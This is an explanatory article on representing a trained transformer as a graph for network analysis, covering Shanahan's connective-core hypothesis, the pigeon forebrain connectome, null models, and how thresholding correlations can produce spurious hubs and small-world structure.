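# Choosing and thresholding graphs to represent a trained transformer for network analysis

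## Graphs, transformers and the idea of a connective core

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Neuroscientists represent brains as graphs, with regions as nodes and fibre tracts as edges, and use standard measures to find the best-connected regions and the groups of regions that mostly connect among themselves. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, also consists of many parts that pass numbers to one another, and researchers have begun to apply the same measures to it. One reason to do so is to learn whether a trained language model shares the few features of layout that the brains of several intelligent animals have in common.

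A transformer has no predefined nodes, so researchers have to choose them before measuring anything. Nodes could be neurons, attention heads, token positions or learned features, and edges could be trained weights, correlations in activity or estimated causal effects. Each choice gives a different graph of the same model, and a hub (an unusually well-connected node) in one graph may be absent from another.

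Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared two such graphs for each of three language models. Both graphs had the model's attention heads as nodes, but one linked them by their trained weights and the other by how closely their activity rises and falls together while the model processes text. The correlation between the two sets of edge weights, over all pairs of heads in different layers, was close to zero in each model, at −0.03 for GPT-2 Small, 0.00 for Pythia-160M and +0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two graphs with unrelated edges could still share a hub, but since a head's total connection strength is the sum of its edge weights, there is little reason to expect the same head to rank first in both.

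Brain researchers have long had a version of this problem. In *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, Rubinov and Sporns (2010) warn that the meaning of a network's layout depends largely on the nature of its nodes and links, and that networks that divide the cortex differently generally cannot be compared quantitatively.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that the layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Both read from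 the residual stream and add their output back into it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

Attention heads move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix the information it copies from those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of its own output vector to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

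Within one pass, computation runs forward. Layer 7 can affect layer 8 but never layer 6, and a token position can affect later positions but never earlier ones. The only loop is from one pass to the next, when the token the model has just produced is added to its input.

Attention heads and neurons also have no private connections to one another. Each adds its output to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which directly connect the two layers even if dozens of others lie between them. Nearly any two parts of a transformer are connected if one comes before the other, so it is usually more useful to ask how strong the connection is and whether the model uses it. The individual coordinates of the residual stream also have no special status,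 because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A graph that uses these coordinates as nodes therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

### Five nodes, six edges

A graph with five nodes can illustrate the vocabulary of network analysis. The nodes, A to E, form two triangles, ABC and CDE, that share node C.

Five nodes allow ten edges and this graph has six, so its density is 0.6. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, which is four for C and two for each of the other nodes. The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, which is one from A to C and two from A to D. The average over all ten pairs is 1.4. A node's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that share an edge. A's two neighbours, B and C, share an edge, so A's clustering is 1. C's four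 neighbours make six pairs, two of which share an edge, so C's clustering is one third. The average clustering over the five nodes is 0.87.

C is a hub by both of the usual criteria. It has the most edges, and it lies on the shortest path between any node on the A–B side and any node on the D–E side. The two sides are modules, as far as so small a graph can have them, meaning groups of nodes linked more densely to each other than to the rest of the graph. C is a connector hub because its edges split evenly between the two modules. The example is too dense to illustrate a small-world network, which is sparse and has more clustering than a comparable random network but a similarly short average path. At a density of 0.6, almost all nodes are close to each other anyway.

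Now give the edges weights. Let A–B and D–E weigh 0.9 each, and the four edges at C only 0.2 each. C still has the highest degree. But its strength, the sum of its edge weights, is 0.8, while every other node has 1.1, so by strength C comes last. If a researcher then drops all edges below a threshold of 0.5, C loses its four edges and the hub is gone. Rubinov and Sporns remark that such thresholds are often arbitrary and recommend that researchers examine a network across a broad range of them. (The opposite accident also happens: a threshold can make hubs out of random numbers.)

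Edges can also have a direction. Suppose all six point forward in the alphabet, much as computation in a transformer runs from earlier layers to later ones. C then has an in-degree of two and an out-degree of two. There is a route from A to E through C, but none from E back to A. Only ten of the twenty ordered pairs of nodes have a route from the first node to the second, and half is the maximum for any directed graph without cycles. An analyst who treats the graph as symmetric will wrongly count routes through C in both directions.

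### What a null model is for

An average clustering of 0.87 cannot be judged high or low on its own, because clustering depends heavily on how many nodes and edges a graph has and how the edges are spread among the nodes. Researchers therefore compare the graph with a null model. They randomise the graph thousands of times while holding chosen properties fixed, then check whether the real value stands out from the randomised ones. If it does not, the fixed properties are enough to explain it. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common method in brain research, which swaps pairs of edges at random while preserving the number of nodes, the density and the degree of every node.

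In the five-node graph, whether the clustering is notable depends on the null model. If we fix only the number of nodes and edges, there are 210 ways to place the six edges. Their clustering averages exactly 0.5 (counting nodes with fewer than two edges as zero), so 0.87 looks high. The hub looks less unusual, because 75 of the 210 graphs, over a third, contain a node connected to all the others. If we also fix each node's degree, C must connect to every other node, and the other four, with one edge left each, must pair off. They can do that in three ways, all of which give two triangles that meet at C and a clustering of 0.87. Under this second null model, the clustering follows from the degrees alone.

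For weighted graphs, a null model should also preserve node strength. Milisav and colleagues worked with a network of the human brain in which about 2% of the nodes were hubs by strength. They made 10,000 randomised versions by edge swapping, and only 0.03% of these had a similar long tail of very strong nodes. Their own algorithm, which preserves each node's strength almost exactly, reproduced the tail every time. A feature that stands out against the edge-swapping null might therefore be due only to a few strong nodes. Rubinov argues more generally, in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, that many analyses in neuroscience test speculative new models against weak null models. For a transformer, a null that ignores the forward order or the shared residual stream would be weak in this way, because the trained model's architecture would be enough to set it apart from the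 null, whatever the model had learned.

### Shanahan's hypothesis

The connective core comes from a theory about animal minds. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist then at Imperial College London, wanted to explain how an animal applies everything it knows to a new situation. One of his examples is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to retrieve a bucket from a tube. She had to combine what she knew about bending things with what she knew about getting food with tools, without any prior sign that the two belonged together. A brain has many specialised processes and far more possible combinations of them, so it cannot have a dedicated connection for every combination that might prove useful.

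*The brain's connective core and its role in animal cognition* (Shanahan, 2012) proposes that the solution is a connective core, "a small set of hub nodes" that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. Information from all over the brain can funnel into this core and fan out again, which, according to the hypothesis, suits it to three jobs.

The connective core broadcasts influence throughout the forebrain. When the sight of the wire excites visual areas, they influence the core, which then activates any forebrain processes related to wires, such as picking up, pecking or prodding. Each process responds or fails to respond by itself, without a central mechanism deciding which ones are relevant.

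The core is also a medium of coupling through which any two processes can influence each other, so new coalitions can form between processes that have no direct connection.

Coalitions also compete for the core, which has limited capacity. Shanahan supposes that the winner takes all of it, rather than sharing it fairly, and shuts out its rivals until it breaks up and another coalition takes over. This is how a massively parallel brain could produce one coherent action at a time, and a series of mental steps, each the outcome of a parallel contest.

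Together, the three jobs come close to describing a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that specialised processes compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts its content to all of them, and that this separates conscious from unconscious processing. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, a later overview of his work, Shanahan recalls wanting to know how the "messy wetware" of a brain could realise such an architecture, in birds as well as in mammals. The question about birds led to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (2013), which reports a core of five interconnected hubs in the pigeon.

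The core is defined by its wiring, but its three roles concern activity. Shanahan mostly describes the roles as things that the wiring makes possible, calling the core a "potential" locus of broadcast and saying that activity in it "can" influence other regions. To infer the flow of information from the wiring, he needs the further premise that a brain region can directly influence only the regions it connects to. This makes brain wiring good evidence of where influence flows. On the Internet, he observes, packets take all sorts of routes, so the cables reveal very little about the traffic. A transformer looks closer to the Internet in this respect. Its parts share one channel that nearly everything can reach, so the premise is much weaker there.

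Even in brains, a connective core and the activity associated with it can occur separately. Shanahan says that a connective core does not guarantee cognitive sophistication, and that such cores may first have evolved because they save space and energy in connecting large numbers of neurons. A model he published in 2010, a modular small-world network of oscillators with no connective core, still produced coalitions that formed, held for a while and broke up. So a graph with a small, central, interlinked set of hubs would support the first part of the hypothesis, and perhaps a capacity for broadcast. A researcher can learn whether rival coalitions compete, and whether one of them shuts out the others, only by observing the system as it runs and intervening in it.

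### Five graphs of one transformer

The simplest graph to define has MLP neurons as nodes and the trained weights between them as edges, so it doesn't depend on any input text. Li and colleagues use attention heads as nodes, and link them either by how strongly an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's input or by the correlation between the sizes of their outputs over a large body of text. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds activation-correlation graphs in which the nodes are the individual numbers in one layer's hidden state and each edge is the correlation between two of them across tokens. The paper uses the word "neurons" for these numbers, but they are not MLP neurons. An attention map has token positions as nodes and the weights one head gives to earlier positions as edges, so each head produces a new graph for every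 text. In the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the main nodes are learned features, which often correspond to a recognisable concept, and the edges are the estimated direct effects of these features on one another and on the output for a single prompt.

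## The pigeon forebrain: a connective core measured in a sparse wiring diagram

Shanahan and four neuroscientists compiled the first wiring diagram of a bird's forebrain. Their paper, *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, draws on more than four decades of tracer studies of the pigeon. In a tracer study, a researcher injects dye into one part of the brain, and nerve fibres carry it to other regions. The dye's final locations show which regions send fibres to the injected part or receive fibres from it.

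The nodes are 52 regions, with no distinction between the left and right hemispheres. Each cell of a 52 by 52 table holds a 1 if some study has demonstrated a connection from one region to the other, and a 0 if none has. The table contains 344 ones. No region has an edge to itself, so there are 52 × 51 = 2,652 possible edges, and the density is 344 / 2,652, or about 13%. On average, a region sends connections to 6.6 others and receives connections from 6.6.

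The pigeon wiring diagram is close to an ideal case for network analysis. Anatomists had already drawn the region borders for other purposes, each edge is a physical pathway, and nobody had to pick a threshold. Even so, the small-world result depends on the null model, and different measures of the core give different sets of members.

### The small-world index under two null models

The small-world index compares a network's clustering and average path length with those of random graphs:

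$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma/\gamma_r}{\lambda/\lambda_r}$$

Here γ is the clustering of the real network, λ is its average path length, and the subscript r marks the averages for the random graphs. An index above 1 means that the ratio of real to random clustering is greater than the ratio of real to random path length. For directed graphs, *Clustering in Complex Directed Networks* (Fagiolo, 2006) defines a node's clustering as the fraction of possible directed triangles between the node and its neighbours that exist.

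The pigeon network has a clustering coefficient of 0.3647 and an average path length of 2.3961. Shanahan and colleagues compared these values with those of two sets of 200 random graphs. One set was meant to match only the network's number of nodes and edges. The other also matched each region's in-degree and out-degree. Edge swapping produces random graphs with these degrees if it respects direction, turning A→B and C→D into A→D and C→B.

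In the published figures, the pigeon network has 1.41 times the clustering (0.3647 / 0.2591) and 1.36 times the path length (2.3961 / 1.7629) of the graphs that match only its size and density. Its small-world index is therefore 1.04, which the paper calls insignificant. Compared with the degree-preserving graphs, it has 1.45 times the clustering (0.3647 / 0.2514) and 1.04 times the path length (2.3961 / 2.3133), which gives an index of 1.40. The claim that the pigeon forebrain is a small-world network is based on this second value, which lies between those for the cortex of the cat (1.30) and the macaque (1.71).

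The stricter null model oddly gives the higher index, and the published figures for the looser one look wrong. With 344 edges, at most 344 of the 2,652 ordered pairs of regions can be one step apart. Even if all the others are two steps apart, the average path length is 1.87, so random graphs of this size and density should not average the published 1.76. The published clustering of 0.26 is also too high, because Fagiolo proves that the expected clustering of a random directed graph equals its density, which is 0.13 here. Both published values fit random graphs with about 688 edges, twice the right number. This could have happened if the program took each region's total degree, in plus out, as the number of connections it sends.

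A rough calculation with the correct density gives a different result. The second row below is this estimate, and the other two rows are the published values.

| Null model | Clustering | Path length | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nodes and edges, as published | 0.26 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| Same nodes and edges, estimated for 344 edges | 0.13 | about 2.26 | about 2.65 |
| Same in-degree and out-degree for every region, as published | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.40 |

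On the corrected figures, the stricter null lowers the index, as expected. Clustering rises from 0.13 in a plain random graph to 0.25 in one with the pigeon's degrees and 0.36 in the pigeon itself, so the unequal degrees account for about half of the excess. The pigeon's clustering is still 7.4 standard deviations above the mean of the degree-preserving graphs. The small-world claim still holds, but most of an index of 2.65 would have reflected only that some regions have many more connections than others.

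Indices computed against plain random graphs are also hard to compare between networks, because a random graph's clustering falls with its density. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, report an index of 141 for a graph of the fruit fly brain with nearly 128,000 neurons as nodes. The index is this high even though the fly's clustering is only 0.046, far below the pigeon's, because two neurons picked at random are connected with a probability of 0.00016, and a random graph that sparse has almost no clustering.

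### Five connector hubs

To find hubs, Shanahan and colleagues began with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

$$BC(h) = \sum_{i \neq j \neq h} \frac{g_{ij}(h)}{g_{ij}}$$

For each pair of other regions, g is the number of shortest paths from one to the other, and g(h) is the number of those that run through region h. If there are four shortest paths and one runs through h, that pair adds a quarter to h's total. The measure assumes that traffic takes the shortest path and that every pair of regions matters equally.

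The paper classifies five regions as hubs. They have the highest betweenness and are the only regions in the top ten for both in-degree and out-degree. AI and AD, two parts of the arcopallium, have premotor functions. NCL, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is the region that researchers most often compare with the mammalian prefrontal cortex. APH is the parahippocampal area, and CDL has connections similar to those of the mammalian cingulate cortex.

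A hub could still serve only its own module. The participation coefficient measures how widely a region's connections spread over the modules:

$$P(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_c \left(\frac{k_i^{in}(c)}{k_i^{in}}\right)^2 + \sum_c \left(\frac{k_i^{out}(c)}{k_i^{out}}\right)^2\right)$$

The fractions are the shares of region i's incoming and outgoing connections that link it to module c. P is 0 if all the connections are with one module, 0.5 if they split evenly between two, and 0.8 if they split evenly among five. All five hubs score above 0.35, so the paper classes them as connector hubs. This standard is fairly lenient, since a region with 77% of its connections in one module and 23% in another would meet it.

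The result also depends on how the regions are divided into modules. The search algorithm always returned two large modules, which it could divide into seven smaller ones. The researchers adjusted the division by hand to get five, which made more anatomical sense and raised the modularity score (the share of edges inside modules, minus the share expected from the degrees alone) from 0.28 to 0.30. With only two modules, no region could have had a participation score above 0.5.

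### Three measures of the core

Shanahan's definition of a connective core also requires the hubs to be richly connected to each other. The paper tests this with three more measures, each of which gives a different result.

The k-core of a network is what is left after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than k remaining connections. It identifies nodes whose neighbours are also well connected. The pigeon network has k-cores up to k = 10, but the last of these still contains about half of the regions, far too many for a core. Shanahan and colleagues therefore looked at the order in which these last regions are removed. Four of the hubs are in the final group, and AD is in the group before it. The two groups together contain 11 regions, so this measure is consistent with the five hubs but would not have singled them out.

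The rich-club coefficient asks directly how densely the best-connected nodes link to each other:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{E_k}{N_k(N_k - 1)}, \qquad \phi_{norm}(k) = \frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{rand}(k)}$$

N is the number of nodes at or above a given rank by total degree, and E is the number of directed edges among them. Well-connected nodes tend to link to each other even by chance, so one divides the rich-club coefficient by its average over degree-preserving random graphs. A ratio above 1 indicates a rich club.

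In the pigeon, only AI, AD and NCL qualify. These three have the highest total degrees, counting edges in the published table, and all six possible connections among them exist, so their coefficient is 1. CDL has the fourth-highest degree but no connections to or from any of the three, so adding it lowers the coefficient to 6 / 12. APH is fifth and has connections to and from both AI and CDL, so adding it gives 10 / 20.

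Half of all possible connections is still almost four times the density of the whole network. But hubs are also densely connected in random graphs that preserve each node's degree. AI sends 21 connections and NCL receives 18, so a standard estimate of the probability of a random edge from AI to NCL is 21 × 18 / 344, or 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula breaks down for nodes with this many connections, but it shows that such an edge is likely even if hubs have no special tendency to connect. This makes even the club of three weaker evidence than it first appears. The paper requires only a ratio above 1, and no random graph can have a coefficient above 1, so any fully connected club passes unless it is also fully connected in every random graph.

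Whether a network appears to have a rich club can depend on the null model. Milisav and colleagues looked for one in two data sets of weighted human brain networks, and in one data set they found it only when comparing against random graphs that preserved each node's strength as well as its degree. A rich club can also be large. Lin and colleagues count about 40,000 neurons, 30% of the brain, in the fly's rich club, though they describe their exact cutoff as arbitrary. The fly's network stays in one piece until they have removed about 60% of all neurons, starting with the best connected, so its connectedness does not depend on a few hubs.

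Both the k-core and the rich club favour nodes with many connections. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, point out that a core could have ordinary degrees. They describe a network in which several modules connect only through a central one. Every path between two outer modules crosses the centre, yet its nodes have no more edges than anyone else's. To detect such a core, they multiply the density of a set of nodes S by its share of the whole network's betweenness:

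$$KC(S) = \frac{E_S}{N_S(N_S - 1)} \sum_{i \in S} bc(i)$$

The set with the highest score is the knotty centre. With 52 regions there are more than four quadrillion possible sets, so the algorithm first tries all combinations of the nodes with the highest betweenness, ten at a time, and then adds single nodes for as long as the score rises. It may not find the highest-scoring set.

In the pigeon, the knotty centre consists of AI, AD, NCL and MD (the dorsal mesopallium), although MD is not one of the five hubs. Under the formula, adding MD raises the set's score because MD has connections in both directions with each of the other three, so it keeps the density at 1 and adds its share of betweenness. The set of all five hubs has a density of only 0.5, so it would outscore even the club of AI, AD and NCL only if APH and CDL together had more betweenness than those three combined.

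| Region | Total connections (counted from the published table) | Hub | Rich club | Knotty centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 42 | yes | yes | yes |
| NCL | 37 | yes | yes | yes |
| AD | 31 | yes | yes | yes |
| CDL | 28 | yes | no | no |
| APH | 27 | yes | no | no |
| MD | 21 | no | no | yes |

Shanahan and colleagues write that the five hubs "might be designated the connective core" and that the last two measures give this qualified support. The three regions on which the measures agree all belong to the module the paper calls associative, and regions in one module tend to be well connected to each other anyway. APH and CDL belong to another module, around the hippocampus, and the only direct link between the two groups of hubs is between AI and APH. The case for a core of five therefore rests mostly on how central each hub is, and much less on how well the hubs connect to each other.

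### What a zero in the table means

All these measures treat a 0 as the absence of a connection, but it only means that nobody has reported one. The pigeon data are fairly good in this respect because each of the 52 regions was targeted by at least one tracer study, which gave researchers a chance to find every pathway. Still, six zeros keep CDL out of the rich club, and a more sensitive experiment could detect some of these connections. No independent map exists to check them against. *Connectomes*, a 2023 review, lists the pigeon connectome as the only one available for any bird.

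Research on mammals suggests that the pigeon's wiring diagram may be missing connections. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* gives densities of 0.30 for the cat and 0.33 for the macaque, both from older collections of tracer studies like the pigeon's. Newer experiments, which count labelled cells far more thoroughly, find many more connections. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) puts the density at 0.62 for the macaque and the marmoset and 0.97 for the mouse, where nearly every cortical area connects directly to every other.

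At such densities the small-world index stops being informative, because a randomised graph with that many edges has high clustering and short paths too. In the macaque network, according to *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*, clustering is only 1.04 times that of the randomised versions. The size of the regions matters as well. Hilgetag and Goulas (2015), in *Is the brain really a small-world network?*, cite a human network with a density of 26% when its regions are large and 3% when they are small. So "brains are sparse" is safe to say of individual neurons, but between regions it depends on the method and the map. (The dense layers of a transformer are an extreme case of the same problem.)

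One remedy is to weight the edges. Hilgetag and Goulas note that the number of labelled neurons in a pathway ranges from fewer than 10 to more than 100,000. The pigeon table enters a 1 for every connection, regardless of its strength, and does not record whether the connection excites or inhibits its target.

Two further assumptions fit a brain better than they would fit elsewhere. The first is Shanahan's premise that a region directly influences only the regions it connects to. Betweenness and path length both depend on this premise. The second is that the network has loops. The pigeon forebrain has many, and all ten connections among the five hubs form two-way pairs. In the cat and macaque data of *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, nearly three quarters of the connections are reciprocal.

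### A rich club made of information flow

Wiring shows where influence can travel. Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, tried to measure where it does travel, using brain scans of 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks. Their nodes are 80 brain regions. The edge from region X to region Y measures how much X's recent activity helps to predict Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past predicts. They divide this by how well the two pasts together predict Y, so that they can sum the results across pairs.

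Two signals can seem related just because both change slowly. To rule this out, the researchers shifted each recording in time by a random amount, moving the part that ran off one end back to the other. This preserves each signal's rhythm but destroys the relative timing between signals. It serves the same purpose for activity data as edge swapping does for a wiring diagram.

They then searched for a "functional rich club", a set of regions with a high value of

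$$G = W + I - O$$

where W is the flow among the members, I is the flow they receive from the rest of the brain and O is the flow they send to it. (The paper writes the formula with each region's total inflow and outflow, but it reduces to this.) Despite the name, this is a different quantity from the rich-club coefficient. It does not compare the club with degree-preserving random graphs, and it rewards regions that receive much and send little. A region that broadcasts widely, as Shanahan's core should, loses points for it.

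Eight regions belonged to the club in all seven tasks and at rest, among them the left precuneus, the right hippocampus and the right amygdala. Deco and colleagues identify these eight with the global workspace. They also computed an ordinary rich club from the anatomical connections between the same 80 regions. Only two of its ten members, the left precuneus and the right isthmus cingulate, were among the eight. Knowing the members of one club is therefore not enough to identify the members of the other. Some of the difference must come from how the two clubs are defined, so the small overlap does not prove that activity is independent of the wiring.

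To test whether the club matters, the researchers built a computer model of the brain and disabled regions in it. Disabling club members disrupted the flow of information more than disabling other regions, but only when they disabled at least five. This is evidence about the model, whose flows had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured ones. The scans cannot show which region drives which, because, as the paper acknowledges, different causal structures can produce the same observations, and only intervening in the system can tell them apart.

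## Random numbers cut at a threshold: hubs and small worlds without structure

The pigeon's wiring diagram needed no threshold, but most other networks, including nearly every graph of a transformer, start as a table with a number for each pair of nodes, such as a correlation or a trained weight. Researchers make the graph sparse by dropping every pair whose number is below a threshold. This step can produce hubs, clustering and short paths even when the numbers are random.

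### Hubs from a normal distribution

Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, studied a very simple table of this kind. Each pair of nodes has a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two pairs that share a node, such as A–B and A–C, have a correlation of ρ, and pairs that share no node are independent. One can generate the values with

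$$X_{ij} = \sqrt{1-2\rho}\;Y_{ij} + \sqrt{\rho}\,(Z_i + Z_j)$$

Here Z is a node effect, which raises or lowers all of a node's values together, and Y is noise that affects only one pair. Both come from a standard normal distribution. A pair becomes an edge if its value is at least t. The model has no modules and no special nodes, and node effects differ only through ordinary random variation.

In a graph of n nodes, a node with effect z has an expected degree of

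$$k(z) = (n-1)\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-\sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

This example, which is not in the paper, uses 1,000 nodes, a ρ of 0.25 and a threshold of 2 standard deviations. About 2.3% of all pairs pass the threshold, so the average degree is about 23. A node with an effect of 0 has about 10 edges, because only about 1% of its 999 values pass. A node whose effect is 2 standard deviations above average has values centred on 1 instead of 0, so about 12% of them pass and it has about 124 edges. About 23 in every 1,000 nodes have an effect at least that large.

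The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Average degree | Degree of a node with effect 0 | Degree of a node with effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 124 | 500 |
| 2 | 23 | 10 | 124 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 10 |

The ratio between the two nodes grows from 4 to 12 and then to almost 40, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that a modest shift multiplies the number of values above a high threshold.

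The sum of a node's values follows a normal distribution before thresholding, but Cantwell and colleagues show that the degrees afterwards have a heavy tail, which is easy to mistake for the power law that many real networks are supposed to follow. In the illustration, their variance formula gives the degrees a standard deviation of 34, compared with 4.7 in a plain random graph of the same density. The effect requires both a threshold and a nonzero ρ, since thresholding with ρ = 0 produces a plain random graph.

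The hubs are also densely linked to each other. For two nodes with an effect of 2, the value of their pair is centred on 2, so they have an edge half of the time. Two nodes with an effect of 0 have one about 0.2% of the time. The top 23 nodes of this graph would look a lot like a connective core, because they are a small group with many edges and an internal density of at least a half, in a network with an overall density of 2.3%.

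Part of this is expected under a degree-preserving null model. If edges were placed at random with the degrees held fixed, two nodes with 124 edges each would be linked with a probability of 0.68 by the usual estimate, so dense links among the hubs are expected given their degrees. But because this null model takes the degrees as given, comparing the graph with it cannot show that the threshold produced the hubs.

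Clustering rises as well. In the illustration, the chance that two neighbours of a node share an edge is 0.14, six times what it would be in a plain random graph. Cantwell and colleagues find that clustering shrinks towards zero as the network grows if the average degree is fixed, which requires a higher threshold in a larger network. They count this as a difference from real networks. With a fixed threshold, their formula for clustering doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so keeping the top 2.3% of pairs gives 0.14 at any size.

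The node effects that create hubs also shorten paths. In simulations with 100 to 30,000 nodes and an average degree of 5, the average path length within the largest connected part grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of nodes, and so more slowly than in a plain random graph. At the extreme ρ of 0.5, the noise disappears and the node effects alone determine which edges exist. Every node with an edge is then directly connected to the node with the largest effect, so any two of these nodes are at most two steps apart.

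Cantwell and colleagues also set the model's two parameters to match the mean and variance of the degrees in real networks of high-school friends, co-authors and interacting proteins. The model roughly reproduced all three degree distributions, even though their shapes are quite different. However, it generally gave too little clustering, and it produces no modules. The disparity filter, a more sophisticated method of dropping edges, keeps an edge if it is unusually heavy for at least one of its two nodes. The spread of the degrees also increased with ρ under this filter.

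### Why correlations form triangles

The values in this model can be any numbers, whereas correlations have to be consistent with each other. If A correlates with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more.

One can see this by treating each signal as an arrow. After subtracting the signal's mean and scaling it to a standard length, the correlation between two signals is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. If A is 26 degrees from B, and B is 26 degrees from C, then A and C are at most 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of 52 degrees is 0.62. In general,

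$$\rho_{AC} \ge \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}$$

If the values for A–B and B–C are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. With a threshold of 0.6, these two edges would guarantee the edge A–C, and a researcher would learn nothing new about A and C from the triangle.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the correlations fall. If A and B correlate at 0.7, and B and C do too, the lower bound for A and C is about −0.02, so A and C can still be unrelated. But *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) points out that the actual correlation is usually well above the bound. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is the product of the other two, here 0.49.

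These indirect correlations are real, but they don't indicate a direct link. *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices* (Kojaku and Masuda, 2019) gives the example of murder rates and ice-cream sales, which correlate because both rise in hot weather. Raising the threshold is not a reliable way to remove such edges, because it can also remove direct ones. Masuda and colleagues describe two hypothetical trios of variables, one with direct correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 and an indirect one of 0.4, and the other with direct correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 and an indirect one of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the indirect edge from the first trio but removes every edge from the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 corrects the second trio but keeps the indirect edge in the first, which creates a false triangle.

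### A small world of independent signals

Triangles appear in a thresholded correlation network even when the signals are independent. In *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*, Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011) generated series of independent random numbers, computed the absolute correlation of each pair, and kept a fixed share of the strongest pairs as edges. The true correlations were all zero, but correlations measured on finite series scatter around zero, so keeping the strongest 10% of pairs always produces edges.

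They varied the length and smoothness of the series, controlling smoothness by replacing each value with the average of M neighbouring values. To measure clustering, they drew a million sets of three series for each setting. To measure path length, they built 100 networks of 100 nodes each.

At a density of about 0.1, which is typical of published studies, pure noise series with some combinations of length and smoothness gave more than twice the clustering of a random graph. The average path was at most about 1.2 times as long, so the small-world index was roughly 1.7 or more. The excess clustering grew as the series got shorter or smoother and as the threshold got stricter.

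The length of a series matters because it sets the number of dimensions in which the arrows from the last section can point. A centred series of three values is an arrow in a plane, where two arrows close to a third are almost bound to be close to each other. A centred series of 500 values is an arrow in 499 dimensions, so its neighbours can differ from each other in many more directions.

Smoothing has nearly the same effect as shortening, because neighbouring values in a smooth series repeat much of the same information. Bialonski and colleagues give a formula for the effective length:

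$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{\tfrac{2}{3}M + \tfrac{1}{3M}}$$

By this formula, 500 values averaged over windows of 10 are worth only about 75 independent ones.

Networks from short, unsmoothed series had the same degree distribution as a random graph, but smoothing the series spread the degrees much more widely and left some nodes with no edges. Nodes whose series happened to contain more slow fluctuation tended to have more edges. A node can therefore gain edges because its signal changes slowly, even if that signal is unrelated to those of the nodes it connects to.

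The researchers then analyzed electrical recordings of 100 seizures, made inside the brains of 60 people with epilepsy. They compared the network in each 2.5-second window with networks from random signals that had the same mix of slow and fast waves. In the seizure they describe in detail, clustering and path length were clearly higher than in the random networks during the seizure. The difference was smaller before and after it, and almost disappeared with one of the two measures of correlation. The clustering of the random networks also fell during the seizure, as slow waves gave way to faster ones. Tracking only the raw clustering would therefore have confused a change in rhythm with a change in how the brain regions interact.

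For graphs of a transformer, the length of the series is the easier problem to solve, because a language model can process millions of tokens, which makes chance correlations tiny. The triangle bound also applies to exact correlations, so more text will not remove it.

### A small world of sensor positions

The choice of nodes can also create a small world. Bialonski, Horstmann and Lehnertz (2010), in *From brain to earth and climate systems*, recorded the magnetic activity of a healthy person's brain for 16 seconds with 130 sensors. They linked the most strongly correlated pairs of sensors until each sensor had 15 edges on average. The network had 4.21 times the clustering and 1.53 times the path length of degree-preserving random graphs, so it was a small world by the usual standards.

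They then built a second table from only the distances between the sensors, with higher values for closer pairs. The sensors' positions alone were enough to produce the result, giving a network with 4.97 times the clustering and 1.55 times the path length. Sensors that are close together pick up similar signals, and two neighbours of the same sensor are usually close to each other.

In a transformer, depth could act as distance. Components in adjacent layers read almost the same residual stream, so their activity might be similar even if their functions are unrelated.

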